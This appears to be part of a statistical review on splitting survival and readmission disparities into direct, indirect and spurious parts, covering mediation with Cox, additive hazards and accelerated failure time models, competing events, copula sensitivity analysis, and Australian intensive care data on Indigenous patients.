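Survival differences and restricted mean survival times include everyone admitted, so they do not compare two selected sets of survivors. A survival difference also shows how many people are affected. The split of the survival curves is therefore the better main result for a published account of a disparity, with a restricted mean if one number has to cover the whole period.

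Comparing the average time lost to death can give a less decisive answer than a hazard ratio. Martinussen and colleagues reanalysed a trial of interferon in 347 patients with advanced kidney cancer. The hazard ratio was 0.75 (p = 0.01). Over 30 months, patients lost an average of 17.3 months of life with interferon and 19.8 with the comparison treatment. The ratio of these losses was 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 1.04, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

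Analysts who want a rate can use the "average hazard", which is the share of people who have died by time t divided by the restricted mean up to t. *Efficient and Debiased Learning of Average Hazard Under Non-Proportional Hazards* (2026) develops doubly robust estimates of it. Over ten years, the hospital's average hazard is 9.0 deaths per 100 patient-years in group x0 and 13.1 in group x1, a ratio of 1.46. Both quantities in the definition come from the survival curve, so the same chain splits this ratio exactly. *Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators* (2026) favours the cumulative hazard ratio as a robust summary of average hazard ratio effects.

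Using differences between hazards instead of ratios partly avoids the selection problem. Aalen and colleagues show that if group membership adds the same amount to everybody's hazard, frailty has the same distribution among survivors in both arms of a trial. But *Bias of the additive hazard model* (2022) shows that selection still biases the comparison when the added amount varies between people, because those whom the exposure harms least are more likely to survive.

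Hazards are still useful for studying how risk changes over time. Abrahamowicz and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 dialysis patients waiting for a kidney. A transplant multiplied the death rate by 2.8 in the first weeks and by 0.3 after a year or more, which fits a dangerous operation followed by a lasting benefit. Ying and Xu observe that selection alone could produce a similar pattern, if the operation killed the frailest patients and helped nobody. Survival curves can help distinguish these explanations. If transplants helped nobody, the survival curve with a transplant would always stay below the curve without one, so crossing above it shows that some patients benefited.

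The same check works for the direct part of a disparity, because ψ(0,0,0) and ψ(1,0,0) describe the same admitted patients. If group x1's direct path raised every patient's hazard at all times, the ψ(1,0,0) curve could never rise above the ψ(0,0,0) curve, however much selection lowered the hazard ratio. If these curves crossed, the direct path would have to lower some patients' hazard at some point. The two groups' observed curves, however, may cross only because the groups started with different patients.

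## Direct and indirect effects from regression models for survival

To divide a survival gap into direct and indirect parts, most studies use the shortcut described earlier for logistic regression rather than calculating survival curves for mixed scenarios. They add the mediator to the regression and treat the drop in the group's coefficient as the indirect part. *Mediation analysis with a time-to-event outcome* (Lapointe-Shaw, Bouck and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 149 healthcare studies published up to 2016. Of these, 58% used this method or the related "causal steps" of 1986, a checklist for deciding whether a variable is a mediator, and 77% used Cox regression for the outcome.

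### Why comparing two Cox models fails

As in logistic regression, adding a variable can change the group's Cox coefficient even without an indirect path. Suppose we follow equal numbers of the hospital's younger patients from each group for ten years, and assume for now that 40% of each group arrive severely ill. There is then no indirect path and no confounding. A Cox model that includes severity gives a hazard ratio of 1.5, but one that omits it gives about 1.43. Dividing 1.43 by 1.5 gives an indirect factor of 0.95, as though differences in severity protected group x1.

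With the original shares of severe illness, 20% under x0 and 40% under x1, the Cox model without severity gives a hazard ratio of about 1.79, which makes the indirect factor 1.19. But the higher share of severe illness under x1 raises the average hazard at admission by a factor of 1.29, and the exact split of the ten-year cumulative hazard gives an indirect factor of 1.22. Comparing the Cox models with and without severity therefore understates the indirect part on both measures.

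To see why, write the hazard with the mediator included as h(t) × e^(βX + γW). Leaving out W changes a group's hazard to

h(t) × e^(βX) × (average of e^(γW) among members of the group still alive at t)

The selection among survivors described earlier makes the last factor fall at different rates in the two groups, so the hazard ratio changes over time. The smaller Cox model assumes it is constant. Lange and Hansen (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Effects in a Survival Context*, call it mathematically inconsistent to use Cox models both with and without the mediator. The two models are compatible in some exceptional cases, such as when the mediator has no effect on the hazard. *Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference* (2025) constructs a model in which the treatment's log hazard ratio stays the same after averaging over covariates, but the covariates' effects then no longer follow proportional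 hazards.

The error is small when events are rare. If every hazard in the hospital were a tenth as large, about 7% of the younger patients in group x0 and 12% in group x1 would die within ten years, and the comparison would give an indirect factor of about 1.27. But events are not rare in many published studies. Among the Cox studies that Lapointe-Shaw and colleagues reviewed, 48% had an event in at least a tenth of participants, but only 7% mentioned the limitation.

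### Additive hazards

Lange and Hansen replaced the Cox model with an additive hazards model, in which each variable adds to the hazard instead of multiplying it. In its simplest form, the method uses two equations:

hazard at time t = μ(t) + α(t)·X + ρ(t)·Z + β(t)·W

average of W = m + γ·X + δ·Z

The direct effect at time t is α(t), and the indirect effect is γ·β(t), the difference in the mediator multiplied by the extra hazard per unit of the mediator. Both are measured in extra events per unit of person-time.

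Suppose the hospital records severity as a score instead of yes or no, and the equations are

yearly hazard = 0.02 + 0.015·X + 0.02·Z + 0.01·W

average score = 3 + 2·X + 1·Z

At the same age and severity, patients in group x1 have 15 more deaths per 1,000 patient-years, which is the direct effect. Their severity scores are 2 points higher at the same age, and each point adds 10 deaths per 1,000 patient-years, so the indirect effect is 20. The total effect is 35 deaths per 1,000 patient-years.

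Comparing regressions with and without the mediator does work in this model because, as *Regression and Causality* (2020) notes, additive hazards estimates are collapsible. The group's coefficient is 0.035 without the score and 0.015 with it.

Over five years, the direct path adds 0.075 to the cumulative hazard and the indirect path adds 0.10. The direct path therefore multiplies survival by e^−0.075 = 0.928 and the indirect path by e^−0.10 = 0.905, so five-year survival in group x1 is 84% of that for patients of the same age in group x0.

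The observed gap also reflects age, because group x1 is younger. Averaging over the age mixes used throughout, with half of group x0 and a fifth of group x1 older, gives a spurious factor of 1.045. The observed survival ratio is then 0.928 × 0.905 × 1.045 = 0.877. The factors are the same in every order of switching, but only because the equations contain no interactions. Lange and Hansen's method estimates only the direct and indirect effects. It adjusts for age but does not measure how much of the observed gap comes from age.

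The formulas also require the mediator to vary around its average in the same way in both groups. A yes-or-no mediator usually violates this. If severe illness added 0.10 to the yearly hazard and affected 20% of patients under x0 and 40% under x1, the formula would give an indirect cumulative hazard of 0.20 after ten years. The correct figure is 0.156, because the severely ill die sooner, so their share of the survivors shrinks. After one year, the two figures are almost equal. An additive model can also predict an impossible negative hazard for low-risk patients.

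### Rare events and models of survival time

In a 2011 commentary on Lange and Hansen's paper, Tyler VanderWeele showed that a single Cox model that includes the mediator, together with a separate regression for the mediator, can give valid effects when events are rare. The formulas given earlier for odds ratios then apply to hazard ratios. If X and W do not interact, the direct hazard ratio is approximately exp(θ1) and the indirect hazard ratio is approximately exp(θ2·β1), where θ1 and θ2 are the Cox coefficients of X and the mediator W, and β1 is the effect of X on W. The approximation works because almost everyone is still alive when events are rare, so selection among survivors has little effect.

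VanderWeele's other solution does not require rare events. An accelerated failure time model describes survival time itself:

log T = θ0 + θ1·X + θ2·W + θ3·Z + error

If the coefficient for X is −0.4, belonging to group x1 multiplies survival time by e^−0.4, or 0.67. Without an interaction, the direct and indirect time ratios are again exp(θ1) and exp(θ2·β1). In the original hospital, each patient's hazard is constant, so multiplying the hazard by 1.5 divides expected survival time by 1.5. The direct time ratio is therefore 0.67, however common death is.

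Fulcher, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Williams (2016), in *Mediation Analysis for Censored Survival Data under an Accelerated Failure Time Model*, applied this method to 707 adults with HIV. They compared combination therapy with a single drug, using the change in viral load after eight weeks as the mediator. The direct effect on log time to death or an opportunistic infection was 0.48, and the indirect effect was 0.19. Combination therapy therefore multiplied the time to either event by about 1.62 directly and 1.21 through viral load, or 1.95 in total.

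They obtained the 0.19 by multiplying coefficients. Comparing models with and without the mediator gave 0.22, and the two methods can disagree by much more. In their simulation with 30% of survival times censored, multiplying the coefficients gave the right answer, while comparing the models gave an estimate that was off by about 45%, even with larger samples.

Leaving out the mediator adds its variation to the error term, which then no longer follows the assumed distribution. Without censoring, this is mostly harmless because the regression still estimates average log survival time correctly. Tein and MacKinnon (2003), in *Estimating Mediated Effects with Survival Data*, found that the two methods agree for log survival time in that case. With censoring, the regression relies on the wrong distribution to estimate the unseen times.

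### Proportional hazards between scenarios

Tchetgen Tchetgen (2011), in *On Causal Mediation Analysis with a Survival Outcome*, assumes proportional or additive hazards for the population under different exposure scenarios, rather than among people with the same mediator value. The direct and indirect effects are contrasts between those scenarios, so the analyst does not need two incompatible Cox models.

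His estimators extend the double robustness described earlier to several working models. He also provides a sensitivity analysis for hidden causes of the mediator and the outcome.

But the assumption about scenarios can be wrong. In the hospital example, switching the direct path multiplies the group hazard by 1.5 at admission but by 1.38 after ten years. A proportional hazards model would replace that changing ratio with a single number, even if every working model were correct.

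### Mediators measured over time

The methods so far work best with a mediator recorded once, at the start. The HIV study recorded its mediator eight weeks after treatment began, so Fulcher and colleagues had to exclude 12 people who had an event or left follow-up before then.

Repeated measurements make the difficulty worse. Suppose a patient would live for ten days under x1 but die on day five under x0. The mixed scenario that switches only the direct path requires the patient's severity score on day ten under x0, which doesn't exist because the patient would already be dead. *A Causal Mediation Model for Longitudinal Mediators and Survival Outcomes* (2021) points out that exposure also influences earlier survival, which later measurements depend on.

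Using only the last recorded score does not solve this. Vansteelandt, Linder and colleagues (2019), in *Mediation analysis of time-to-event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators*, warn that the time of death may influence the last score because it determines when that score was taken. Using a single early score instead misses later changes and probably makes the indirect effect look too small.

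Vanessa Didelez's 2019 solution splits the exposure into components, like the smoke and nicotine in the earlier example. One component affects the mediator and the other affects survival directly. Aalen, Stensrud and colleagues (2020), in *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis*, combine this approach with additive hazards. If a is the value of the direct component and b the value of the mediator component, survival for people with confounders z is

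Σ over mediator histories of the product, over all intervals, of

P(survive the interval | alive, scores so far, X = a, z) × P(next score | alive, scores so far, X = b, z)

At each measurement, survivors receive scores typical of group b survivors with the same history, so no scores are needed after death. The survivors then face the death rates of group a until the next measurement.

This requires the direct component to affect later scores only through who survives, and the mediator component to affect survival only through the scores. As before, the mediator and survival must have no hidden common causes.

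With additive hazards and a linear model for each score, the cumulative direct effect is the sum of α(t) over time. The cumulative indirect effect is the sum of γ(t)·β(t), where γ(t) is the difference in the latest score between survivors of the two groups with the same background variables. If the hospital's 2-point difference in scores shrinks to 1 point after a year, the indirect effect is 20 deaths per 1,000 patient-years in the first year and 10 afterwards. Over five years, this adds 0.06 to the cumulative hazard, compared with 0.10 if the difference had stayed at 2 points.

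Aalen and colleagues also suggest a tentative correction for errors in measuring the mediator. For example, an analyst might estimate a direct effect of 15 and an indirect effect of 20 deaths per 1,000 patient-years, using severity scores in which a fifth of the variation is noise. Dividing the indirect effect by 0.8 corrects it to 25, and because the total effect stays at 35, the direct effect falls to 10. Noisy severity scores can therefore make a hospital's direct disparity look larger than it is.

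The two components may not exist. Aalen and colleagues applied their method to a trial of intensive blood pressure treatment, with diastolic pressure as the mediator and kidney injury as the outcome. They acknowledge that no current drug changes only diastolic or only systolic pressure, and that the separation cannot be tested directly from the data. Separable components of a patient's sex are also hard to identify.

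Vansteelandt and colleagues reach a similar formula without separate components. They treat survival up to each visit as one of the changing patient characteristics. In their mixed scenario, these characteristics develop as they would under treatment, while the mediator takes the value it would have under control for someone with that history. The indirect effect therefore excludes any effect of treatment on the mediator that passes through survival or other characteristics, such as additional medication.

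Bhandari, Daniels and Siddique (2025), in *Causal mediation analysis for longitudinal and survival data in continuous time*, allow the exposure, confounders and mediator to change with age. They draw each person's mediator value at random from the distribution it would have under the other exposure, given the person's history, instead of using that person's own counterfactual value. This avoids the recanting witness problem when, for example, earlier treatment affects smoking, and smoking then affects both blood pressure and death.

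They estimate the distributions with a flexible Bayesian model and apply it to 2,552 people with high blood pressure to estimate how much of medication's effect on cardiovascular death acts through blood pressure. Participants came to the clinic at different ages and intervals, so the model fills in their values at common ages. They contrast their method with another 2025 method, by Le Bourdonnec and colleagues, which uses differential equations but requires a fixed exposure and cross-world independence.

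### Comparison with the nonparametric split

The table leaves out assumptions about hidden causes, which every causal method here needs in some form.

| Method | Main modelling assumptions | Spurious part? | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Cox models | both have proportional hazards, which is generally impossible | no | change in log hazard ratio |
| Lange and Hansen | additive hazards and a linear mediator model | no | extra events per person-time |
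| VanderWeele, Cox | proportional hazards given the mediator, and rare events | no | hazard ratio |
| VanderWeele, survival time | a regression for log survival time, usually with a chosen error distribution | no | ratio of survival times |
| Tchetgen Tchetgen | proportional or additive hazards between scenarios | no | hazard ratio or difference |
| Aalen and colleagues | additive hazards, linear models for repeated mediators and separable components of exposure | no | hazard difference or survival ratio |
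| Bhandari and colleagues | smooth changes with age and a flexible Bayesian model | no | survival probability at a given age |
| Plečko | no fixed equation for survival, but overlap and a mediator fixed at the start | yes | survival difference, with other scales possible |

The regression methods estimate only direct and indirect effects, so they leave out the spurious part of the gap. In the additive hospital, the total effect over five years is 0.175 on the cumulative hazard scale, while the observed gap is 0.131. The difference of −0.044 is the spurious part, which comes from age.

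The nonparametric split includes that part and allows pathways to interact without requiring an equation for the interaction. But with only a few hundred patients, an additive or survival-time model may give a more precise answer if its equations fit.

For a long hospital stay, the fixed mediator is the larger limitation of Plečko's method. If W contains only severity at admission, the direct part includes any later differences between the groups, including in treatment and new complications. A large direct part could mean that doctors treated equally ill patients from the two groups differently on the first day, or that one group developed more complications in the second week.

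## Competing events and informative censoring

A hospital may also want to know which patients return. A patient who dies at home can't be readmitted, so statisticians call death a competing event for readmission. Ordinary loss to follow-up is different, because a patient who moves away may still enter another hospital without the analyst knowing.

The cumulative incidence function gives the share of people who have had a particular event by time t. For readmission, people who died first stay in the denominator and count as never readmitted. The cumulative incidences of readmission and of death without readmission, plus the share with neither event, add up to 100%.

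Suppose 1,000 patients from each group leave hospital. In the first weeks, 100 patients from group x0 and 400 from group x1 die. Nobody else dies that year, and one in five survivors in each group is readmitted. That makes 180 readmissions in group x0 and 120 in group x1. The cumulative incidence of readmission is lower in group x1 (12% versus 18%) only because more of its members died.

### Splitting the cumulative incidence

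Plečko splits a gap in cumulative incidence the same way as a gap in survival. The outcome Φ is now the probability of readmission by time t for patients with the same X, Z and W, and the three parts again add up to the observed gap.

To see what the parts mean, take the hospital with its constant death rates and let every patient who is alive and not yet readmitted return at a rate of 0.10 a year. For a patient with death rate d, the probability of readmission within ten years is then

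0.10 / (0.10 + d) × (1 − e^(−10 × (0.10 + d)))

| First event within ten years | Group x0 | Group x1 | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 44.1% | 38.0% | −5.8 | −3.6 | +3.3 |
| Death | 40.5% | 51.4% | +10.5 | +5.8 | −5.3 |
| Neither | 15.3% | 10.6% | −4.7 | −2.1 | +2.1 |

The parts are in percentage points, and each column of parts adds up to zero apart from rounding. The direct part for readmission is −5.8 points even though group membership has no influence on the readmission rate. This is because the direct path raises the death rate, which leaves fewer patients to readmit. Plečko lists as a limitation that the split does not separate an effect on the event of interest from an effect on the competing event. Publishing the rows for both events at least shows readers that deaths could explain the fewer readmissions.

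Scientists can know how a treatment changes the cumulative incidence of each competing event and still disagree about the mechanism. *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020) describes two scientists who know these effects for death and kidney events, but cannot agree on how the treatment causes the kidney events.

Plečko's correction for censoring weights a patient readmitted at time M by 1/G(M), where G(M) is the probability of remaining under follow-up until M. His formula for survival curves also includes terms for patients lost to follow-up, which allow a correct survival model to make up for a wrong censoring model. The readmission formula omits these terms, so a correct readmission model cannot make up for a wrong censoring model.

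### Dividing the exposure into two components

Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, split a treatment into two components, much as smoking can be split into smoke and nicotine. One component directly affects only the event of interest, and the other directly affects only the competing event. The separable direct effect is the effect of changing the first component while holding the second fixed, and the separable indirect effect is the effect of changing the second while holding the first fixed.

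One example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), an estrogen used to treat prostate cancer. It suppresses testosterone, which slows the cancer, but it also promotes blood clotting, which can cause fatal heart disease. Fewer men on DES might therefore die of cancer simply because more of them die of heart disease first. Removing the testicles also stops testosterone production but does not add the cardiovascular risk, so it resembles DES without the component that promotes clotting.

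Stensrud and colleagues analyzed a trial with 125 men on high-dose DES and 127 on placebo. They estimated that 21% of men would die of prostate cancer within three years on placebo, 14% on DES, and 15% on a treatment with only the cancer component of DES. The additional deaths from other causes on DES thus account for only about one point of the seven-point reduction, although each estimated risk has a confidence interval about 12 points wide.

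In the hospital example, the direct path can be switched separately for the readmission rate and the death rate. Suppose the direct path also raises the readmission rate, from 0.10 to 0.15 a year. The direct part for readmission is then +5.1 points. This is the sum of −5.8 points through deaths and +10.9 through readmissions if the death rate is switched first, or −6.8 and +11.9 if the readmission rate is switched first. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (Deng, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of interaction between the two events and recommends reporting both orders.

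Unlike the plain split of cumulative incidence, the finer split assumes that readmission and death have no unrecorded common cause. Without this assumption, the analyst cannot tell how many of the patients who died would otherwise have been readmitted. Frailty is an obvious candidate for such a cause. If it affected both events but was unrelated to group, age or severity, the three-part split in the table would still be right, but the division of the direct part between deaths and readmissions would be wrong.

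### Do race and sex have such components?

Stensrud and colleagues discuss a case where the division is contrived. Statins lower cholesterol, which may reduce both deaths and dementia by the same mechanism. To separate the two effects, they imagine a surgical implant that diverts cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. They regard the effects as well defined if such a division is possible in principle, but warn that a convoluted division makes the assumptions harder to judge. In *Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events*, Valtanen, Härkänen and colleagues (2026) object that requiring a feasible division may be too restrictive, since a lifestyle programme, for example, inevitably affects many causes of illness and death.

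Race and sex look more like the lifestyle programme than like DES. Sex may affect both readmission and death through the same biology, and race may affect both through distance from a clinic or distrust of doctors. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) adds that the separable effects amount to direct and indirect effects when neither component changes a common cause of the two events. Group membership changes such a common cause if it affects how a patient's illness develops after discharge.

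As with names on résumés, the most promising component is the patient's race or sex as perceived by the doctor who decides on readmission. But this component would probably affect death as well as readmission. If the doctor turns away a patient who needs a bed, that patient becomes more likely to die at home, which raises the death rate among people who have not been readmitted.

A more modest analysis estimates how many patients in group x1 would be readmitted if their death rates were those of group x0 patients of the same age and severity, without splitting the disparity into components. Deng and colleagues call this kind of contrast a stochastic interventional effect, because the analyst specifies the death rates instead of asking when a particular person would have died. It still requires that readmission and death have no unrecorded common cause. They show that this approach, separable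 effects and natural effects can all lead to the same formula, in which case they give the same estimate but differ in what it means and what the analyst must assume.

### Mediators and competing events together

Deng and colleagues also include a mediator, and split the effect of a treatment on cumulative incidence into three parts: through the mediator, directly on the event of interest, and through the competing event. With the report's switch c for the confounders added, each value in the chain is

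Σ P(z | c) × P(w | b, z) × P(readmission by t | readmission rates of group a₁, death rates of group a₂, z, w)

with the sum taken over z and w. The mediated part still combines two routes, because severe illness changes both the readmission rate and the death rate. The data cannot separate them, because severity is a recanting witness.

In *A path-specific effect approach to mediation analysis with time-varying mediators*, Domingo-Relloso, Zhang and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026) face the same limit with repeated measurements. They treat death as a further mediator and do not divide the exposure into components, because they consider such a division unrealistic in many settings. The blood pressure effect includes any route from exposure through blood pressure to death, so the effect through death covers only deaths that the exposure causes in other ways.

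One study examined arsenic and cardiovascular disease in 2,925 American Indian adults. Raising arsenic exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with 369 extra cases per 100,000 person-years. The direct effect added 331 cases and the path through blood pressure added 47, while deaths from other causes prevented 9. The interval for the last figure runs from 22 cases prevented to 5 added, so the data do not establish that these deaths prevented any cases. The article's results table gives the figure of 9 prevented cases, but its text gives 26.

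### What if nobody died first?

Valtanen and colleagues start from a world without the competing event. In the hospital with the higher readmission rate for group x1, 63.2% of group x0's patients would return within ten years if nobody died, and 77.7% would do so with group x1's direct path. The difference of 14.5 points is the "controlled direct effect". Three further terms lead back to the real direct part of +5.1 points:

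- −2.6 points because some of the extra readmissions would come too late, after deaths at group x0's rate;
- −1.0 point because group x1's higher death rate prevents still more of the extra readmissions;
- −5.8 points because the higher death rate also prevents readmissions that would have happened at group x0's readmission rate.

Stensrud and colleagues object that nobody has proposed an intervention that prevents all deaths from other causes, so it is unclear what a world without those deaths would be like. The figures above also assume that, among patients of the same age and severity, those who died would have been no more likely to return, had they lived, than those who survived. If the sickest patients in such a group were the ones who died, more of them would have returned than the figures assume.

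In the example of 1,000 patients per group, the records alone don't determine what the readmission rates would have been without deaths. If none of the patients who died would have been readmitted, the rates would be 18% in group x0 and 12% in group x1. If all of them would have been, the rates would be 28% and 52%. Any rates in between also fit the data, so an analyst needs an assumption about how the times of death and readmission are related. If they are dependent, death is informative censoring, because its timing carries information about readmission.

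### The copula

Plečko states this assumption with a copula, a function that combines two separate survival curves into the probability of having escaped both events. Let S(t) be the probability of no readmission by time t if nobody died, G(t) the probability of being alive at time t, and S_all(t) the observed share of people with neither event. Plečko uses the Archimedean family, in which a decreasing function φ turns the combination into a sum:

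φ(S_all(t)) = φ(S(t)) + φ(G(t))

If φ(u) = −log(u), the two times are independent and S_all = S × G. A common alternative is the Clayton copula, which has φ(u) = u^(−θ) − 1. It results when each patient has an unrecorded frailty that multiplies both of their hazards and follows a gamma distribution with variance θ.

Kendall's tau (τ) is the usual measure of the strength of the dependence. For two patients picked at random, tau is the probability that the one who would return later would also die later, minus the probability that the one who would return later would die earlier. At τ = 0.5, the orders agree for 75% of pairs. For the Clayton copula, θ = 2τ / (1 − τ).

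The recovery of S works forward in time, one event at a time. In group x1, the deaths come first. They lower S_all from 1 to 0.6 while S stays at 1, so G must be 0.6. The readmissions then lower S_all to 0.48 while G stays at 0.6. With τ = 0.5, θ is 2 and

S = (0.48⁻² − 0.6⁻² + 1)^(−1/2) = 0.625

So 37.5% of group x1 would have returned if nobody had died. The result depends heavily on τ:

| Kendall's tau | Readmission without deaths, group x0 | Group x1 |
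|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| 0.5 | 23.2% | 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 27.1% | 50.9% |

Group x1's recorded readmission rate is 6 points lower than the other group's, but at τ = 0.5 it would be 14 points higher if nobody died. Plečko therefore treats τ as a sensitivity parameter and repeats his readmission analysis with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. He expects τ to be positive because poor general health makes both death and readmission more likely. Varying τ does not test the choice of copula family, which is a further assumption.

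This recovery uses only each patient's first event, but hospital registries often also record deaths after readmission. With these records, the analyst can estimate G directly and reject combinations of copula and τ that imply a different death curve.

### Both events in the same interval

The step-by-step recovery requires knowing which event came first. Plečko estimates cumulative incidence only at fixed times, and both curves may rise between one time and the next. He proves that S then lies between two limits, one for each possible order of the events.

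If the hospital had only year-end totals for group x1, it would not know whether the readmissions or the deaths came first. If all the readmissions came first, no death would have prevented one, and the readmission rate without deaths would be 12%. If all the deaths came first, the rate would be 37.5%, as before, at τ = 0.5. Plečko uses the midpoint, here 24.8%, and continues the calculation from that value. With shorter intervals, fewer contain both events, and the two limits move closer together.

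The limits apply to one interval and take the starting values of S and G as known. Because the method carries only midpoints forward, the limits for later intervals omit the uncertainty from earlier ones. An analyst should therefore check that a finer time grid gives nearly the same curve.

### Individuals or the whole group

Plečko gives two ways to apply the copula. The first applies it among individuals with the same X, Z and W. Tau then describes only the dependence that remains after accounting for age, severity and other recorded variables, such as dependence due to unrecorded frailty. The analyst recovers a readmission curve for each kind of patient and averages the curves to obtain ψ. Each step of the recovery is non-linear, which makes a doubly robust estimate difficult, so Plečko uses a plug-in estimate instead.

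The second option is to apply the copula at the level of the whole group. The analyst first estimates the cumulative incidences of both events for a scenario such as ψ(1,0,0), using doubly robust methods, and then applies the copula once to these averages. To get an interval, Plečko repeats the recovery with many pairs of curves within their confidence limits and reports the highest and lowest results. He uses this version for his readmission study.

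The same τ means different things in the two versions, because at group level it also includes dependence due to recorded variables. Suppose half of the patients in a group are high-risk. Among high-risk patients, half die and half of the survivors return. Among low-risk patients, both fractions are a tenth. If the two events are independent within each risk level, 30% of the group would return if nobody died. Setting τ to zero for the whole group gives 24.3%, because it ignores that the patients who died were mostly high-risk.

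This matters for the three-part split because switching the indirect or spurious path changes the mix of patients, which changes the dependence at group level. Using one τ for every scenario can then wrongly attribute part of that change to a pathway. Applying the copula at the individual level avoids this problem if the remaining dependence is the same for every kind of patient, but it loses the doubly robust estimates' protection against a wrong model.

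## Applied results: intensive care outcomes and survival prediction models

Plečko applied the split of survival curves to deaths after intensive care in Australia. The data come from the registry of the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society, which receives records from 98% of Australia's intensive care units. The study covers 249,958 patients who entered intensive care at 181 hospitals between January 2023 and July 2024. Of these, 10,436 (4.2%) were Indigenous, meaning Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people. The variables have these roles:

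- X: Indigenous (x0) or non-Indigenous (x1);
- Z: age, sex and the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode;
- W: the main diagnosis, whether the admission was planned, and the risk of death predicted by APACHE III, a standard severity score;
- outcomes: time to death, from the registry or the national death index, and time to readmission to intensive care.

### Deaths over 180 days

For the first three weeks after admission, non-Indigenous patients had an increasing survival advantage. The gap then narrowed, and by day 180 the estimate favoured Indigenous patients. The 95% confidence intervals include zero after day 80. On its own, this curve suggests a brief early disadvantage for Indigenous patients, but it is the sum of three parts that nearly cancel:

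| Part | Who survives better | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Indigenous patients | grows until about day 50, then levels off |
| Indirect | non-Indigenous patients | almost 3 percentage points around day 50, and still growing at day 180 |
| Spurious | Indigenous patients | grows until day 180 |

Plečko attributes the indirect part to the heavier burden of chronic and acute illness among Indigenous patients, and the spurious part to their younger age. A three-point difference is large when fewer than 10% of patients die. Because the total gap is close to zero at day 180, the direct and spurious parts together must be about as large as the indirect part.

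When a survival difference stays level, equal numbers die in both scenarios from then on. The direct advantage therefore arises within about seven weeks of admission, while the disadvantage from illness keeps growing for months.

The small share of Indigenous patients is less of a problem here than in the hospital example, because Plečko starts the chain from the smaller group. Both mixed values use the death rates of non-Indigenous patients, who are numerous. In the correction for ψ(1,0,0), a non-Indigenous patient whose characteristics are equally common in both groups has a weight of about 1, not 83.

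### Readmissions

To estimate readmissions in the absence of deaths, Plečko ran the copula analysis with tau at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 and reported the widest confidence limits across the three values. Indigenous patients had more readmissions, and the gap grew over time. The indirect part corresponded to more deaths and readmissions for these patients, and the spurious part to fewer of both. The direct part corresponded to fewer deaths but more readmissions.

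Plečko writes that the confidence limits in this analysis do not allow definitive conclusions about effect sizes. The direct part also depends on tau. A higher tau implies that more of the patients who died would otherwise have been readmitted. Because the non-Indigenous direct path has more deaths, a higher tau should shrink the excess of Indigenous readmissions.

### Selection by admission

The registry includes only patients admitted to intensive care. If the two groups are admitted at different levels of illness, comparing them after admission can produce a nonzero direct part even when group membership has no effect on survival.

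Suppose that among both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people of the same age and recorded severity, half are frail and have a 20% risk of death, and half are robust and have a 4% risk. The registry does not record frailty. All of the Indigenous people enter intensive care. So do all of the frail non-Indigenous people, but only a quarter of the robust ones, because family doctors treat the rest in time. Mortality in intensive care is then 12% for Indigenous patients and 16.8% for non-Indigenous patients. The split would show a direct advantage of 4.8 points for Indigenous patients, although nobody's risk depends on their group.

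Plečko, Secombe and colleagues propose this kind of explanation in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025). They split the difference in hospital death rates between majority and minority intensive care patients, using data from the Australian registry for 2018 to 2024 and from one Boston hospital for 2008 to 2019. The table gives the majority's death rate minus the minority's, in percentage points, so a positive number favours the minority.

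| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,035,890 | 38,844 |
| Minority patients | 38,736 Indigenous | 4,640 African-American |
| Direct | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Indirect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Spurious | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Total disparity | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The total disparities have opposite signs, but each part has the same sign in both countries. The direct advantage appeared among medical patients but not surgical patients. Plečko and colleagues think a biological cause is unlikely, because it should also appear among surgical patients and because the two minorities have very different ancestry. They suggest that poor access to primary care allows preventable conditions to worsen until minority patients need intensive care. In this explanation, majority patients get earlier treatment, so only their more severe cases reach intensive care.

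To test this, they compared admissions with census data. After adjustment for age, Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely after planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age group and admission type, the direct advantage tended to be larger where the excess of Indigenous admissions was larger (correlation 0.45).

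That correlation is weaker evidence than its published interval of 0.22 to 0.68 suggests. The interval comes from resampling patients, so it does not account for 12 combinations lining up by chance. For 12 independent points, the usual interval would be about −0.17 to 0.81. High admission rates also do not necessarily mean that patients arrive less ill. If a disease were 2.8 times as common among Indigenous people at every level of severity, their admissions would rise but their mix of severity would stay the same. Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked data on how common each disease is.

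Selection is still a plausible explanation, so the direct part is not evidence of better treatment for Indigenous patients. The direct part also does not measure deaths in the wider population. If Indigenous patients with medical conditions had a death rate a tenth lower than other patients, their 2.8-fold admission rate would still produce about 2.5 times as many deaths per head of population.

Admission to intensive care also makes the spurious part harder to interpret. In the Australian data, the median age was 51 for Indigenous patients and 67 for others. Plečko and colleagues attribute the younger age mainly to chronic illness and poor access to primary care. Being Indigenous does not change a person's age, but it may affect the age at which they become ill enough for intensive care. Some of the "spurious" advantage of being younger may therefore result from earlier illness.

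### A conflicting result from the same registry

A conventional regression gave the opposite sign for the comparison between similar patients. Secombe, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people admitted to intensive care*, followed 330,712 admissions from 2017 to 2019 for up to a year. The unadjusted hazard ratio for Indigenous compared with non-Indigenous patients was 1.01. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, severity, hospital type, state or territory, remoteness and socioeconomic status, it was 1.20 (interval 1.14 to 1.27).

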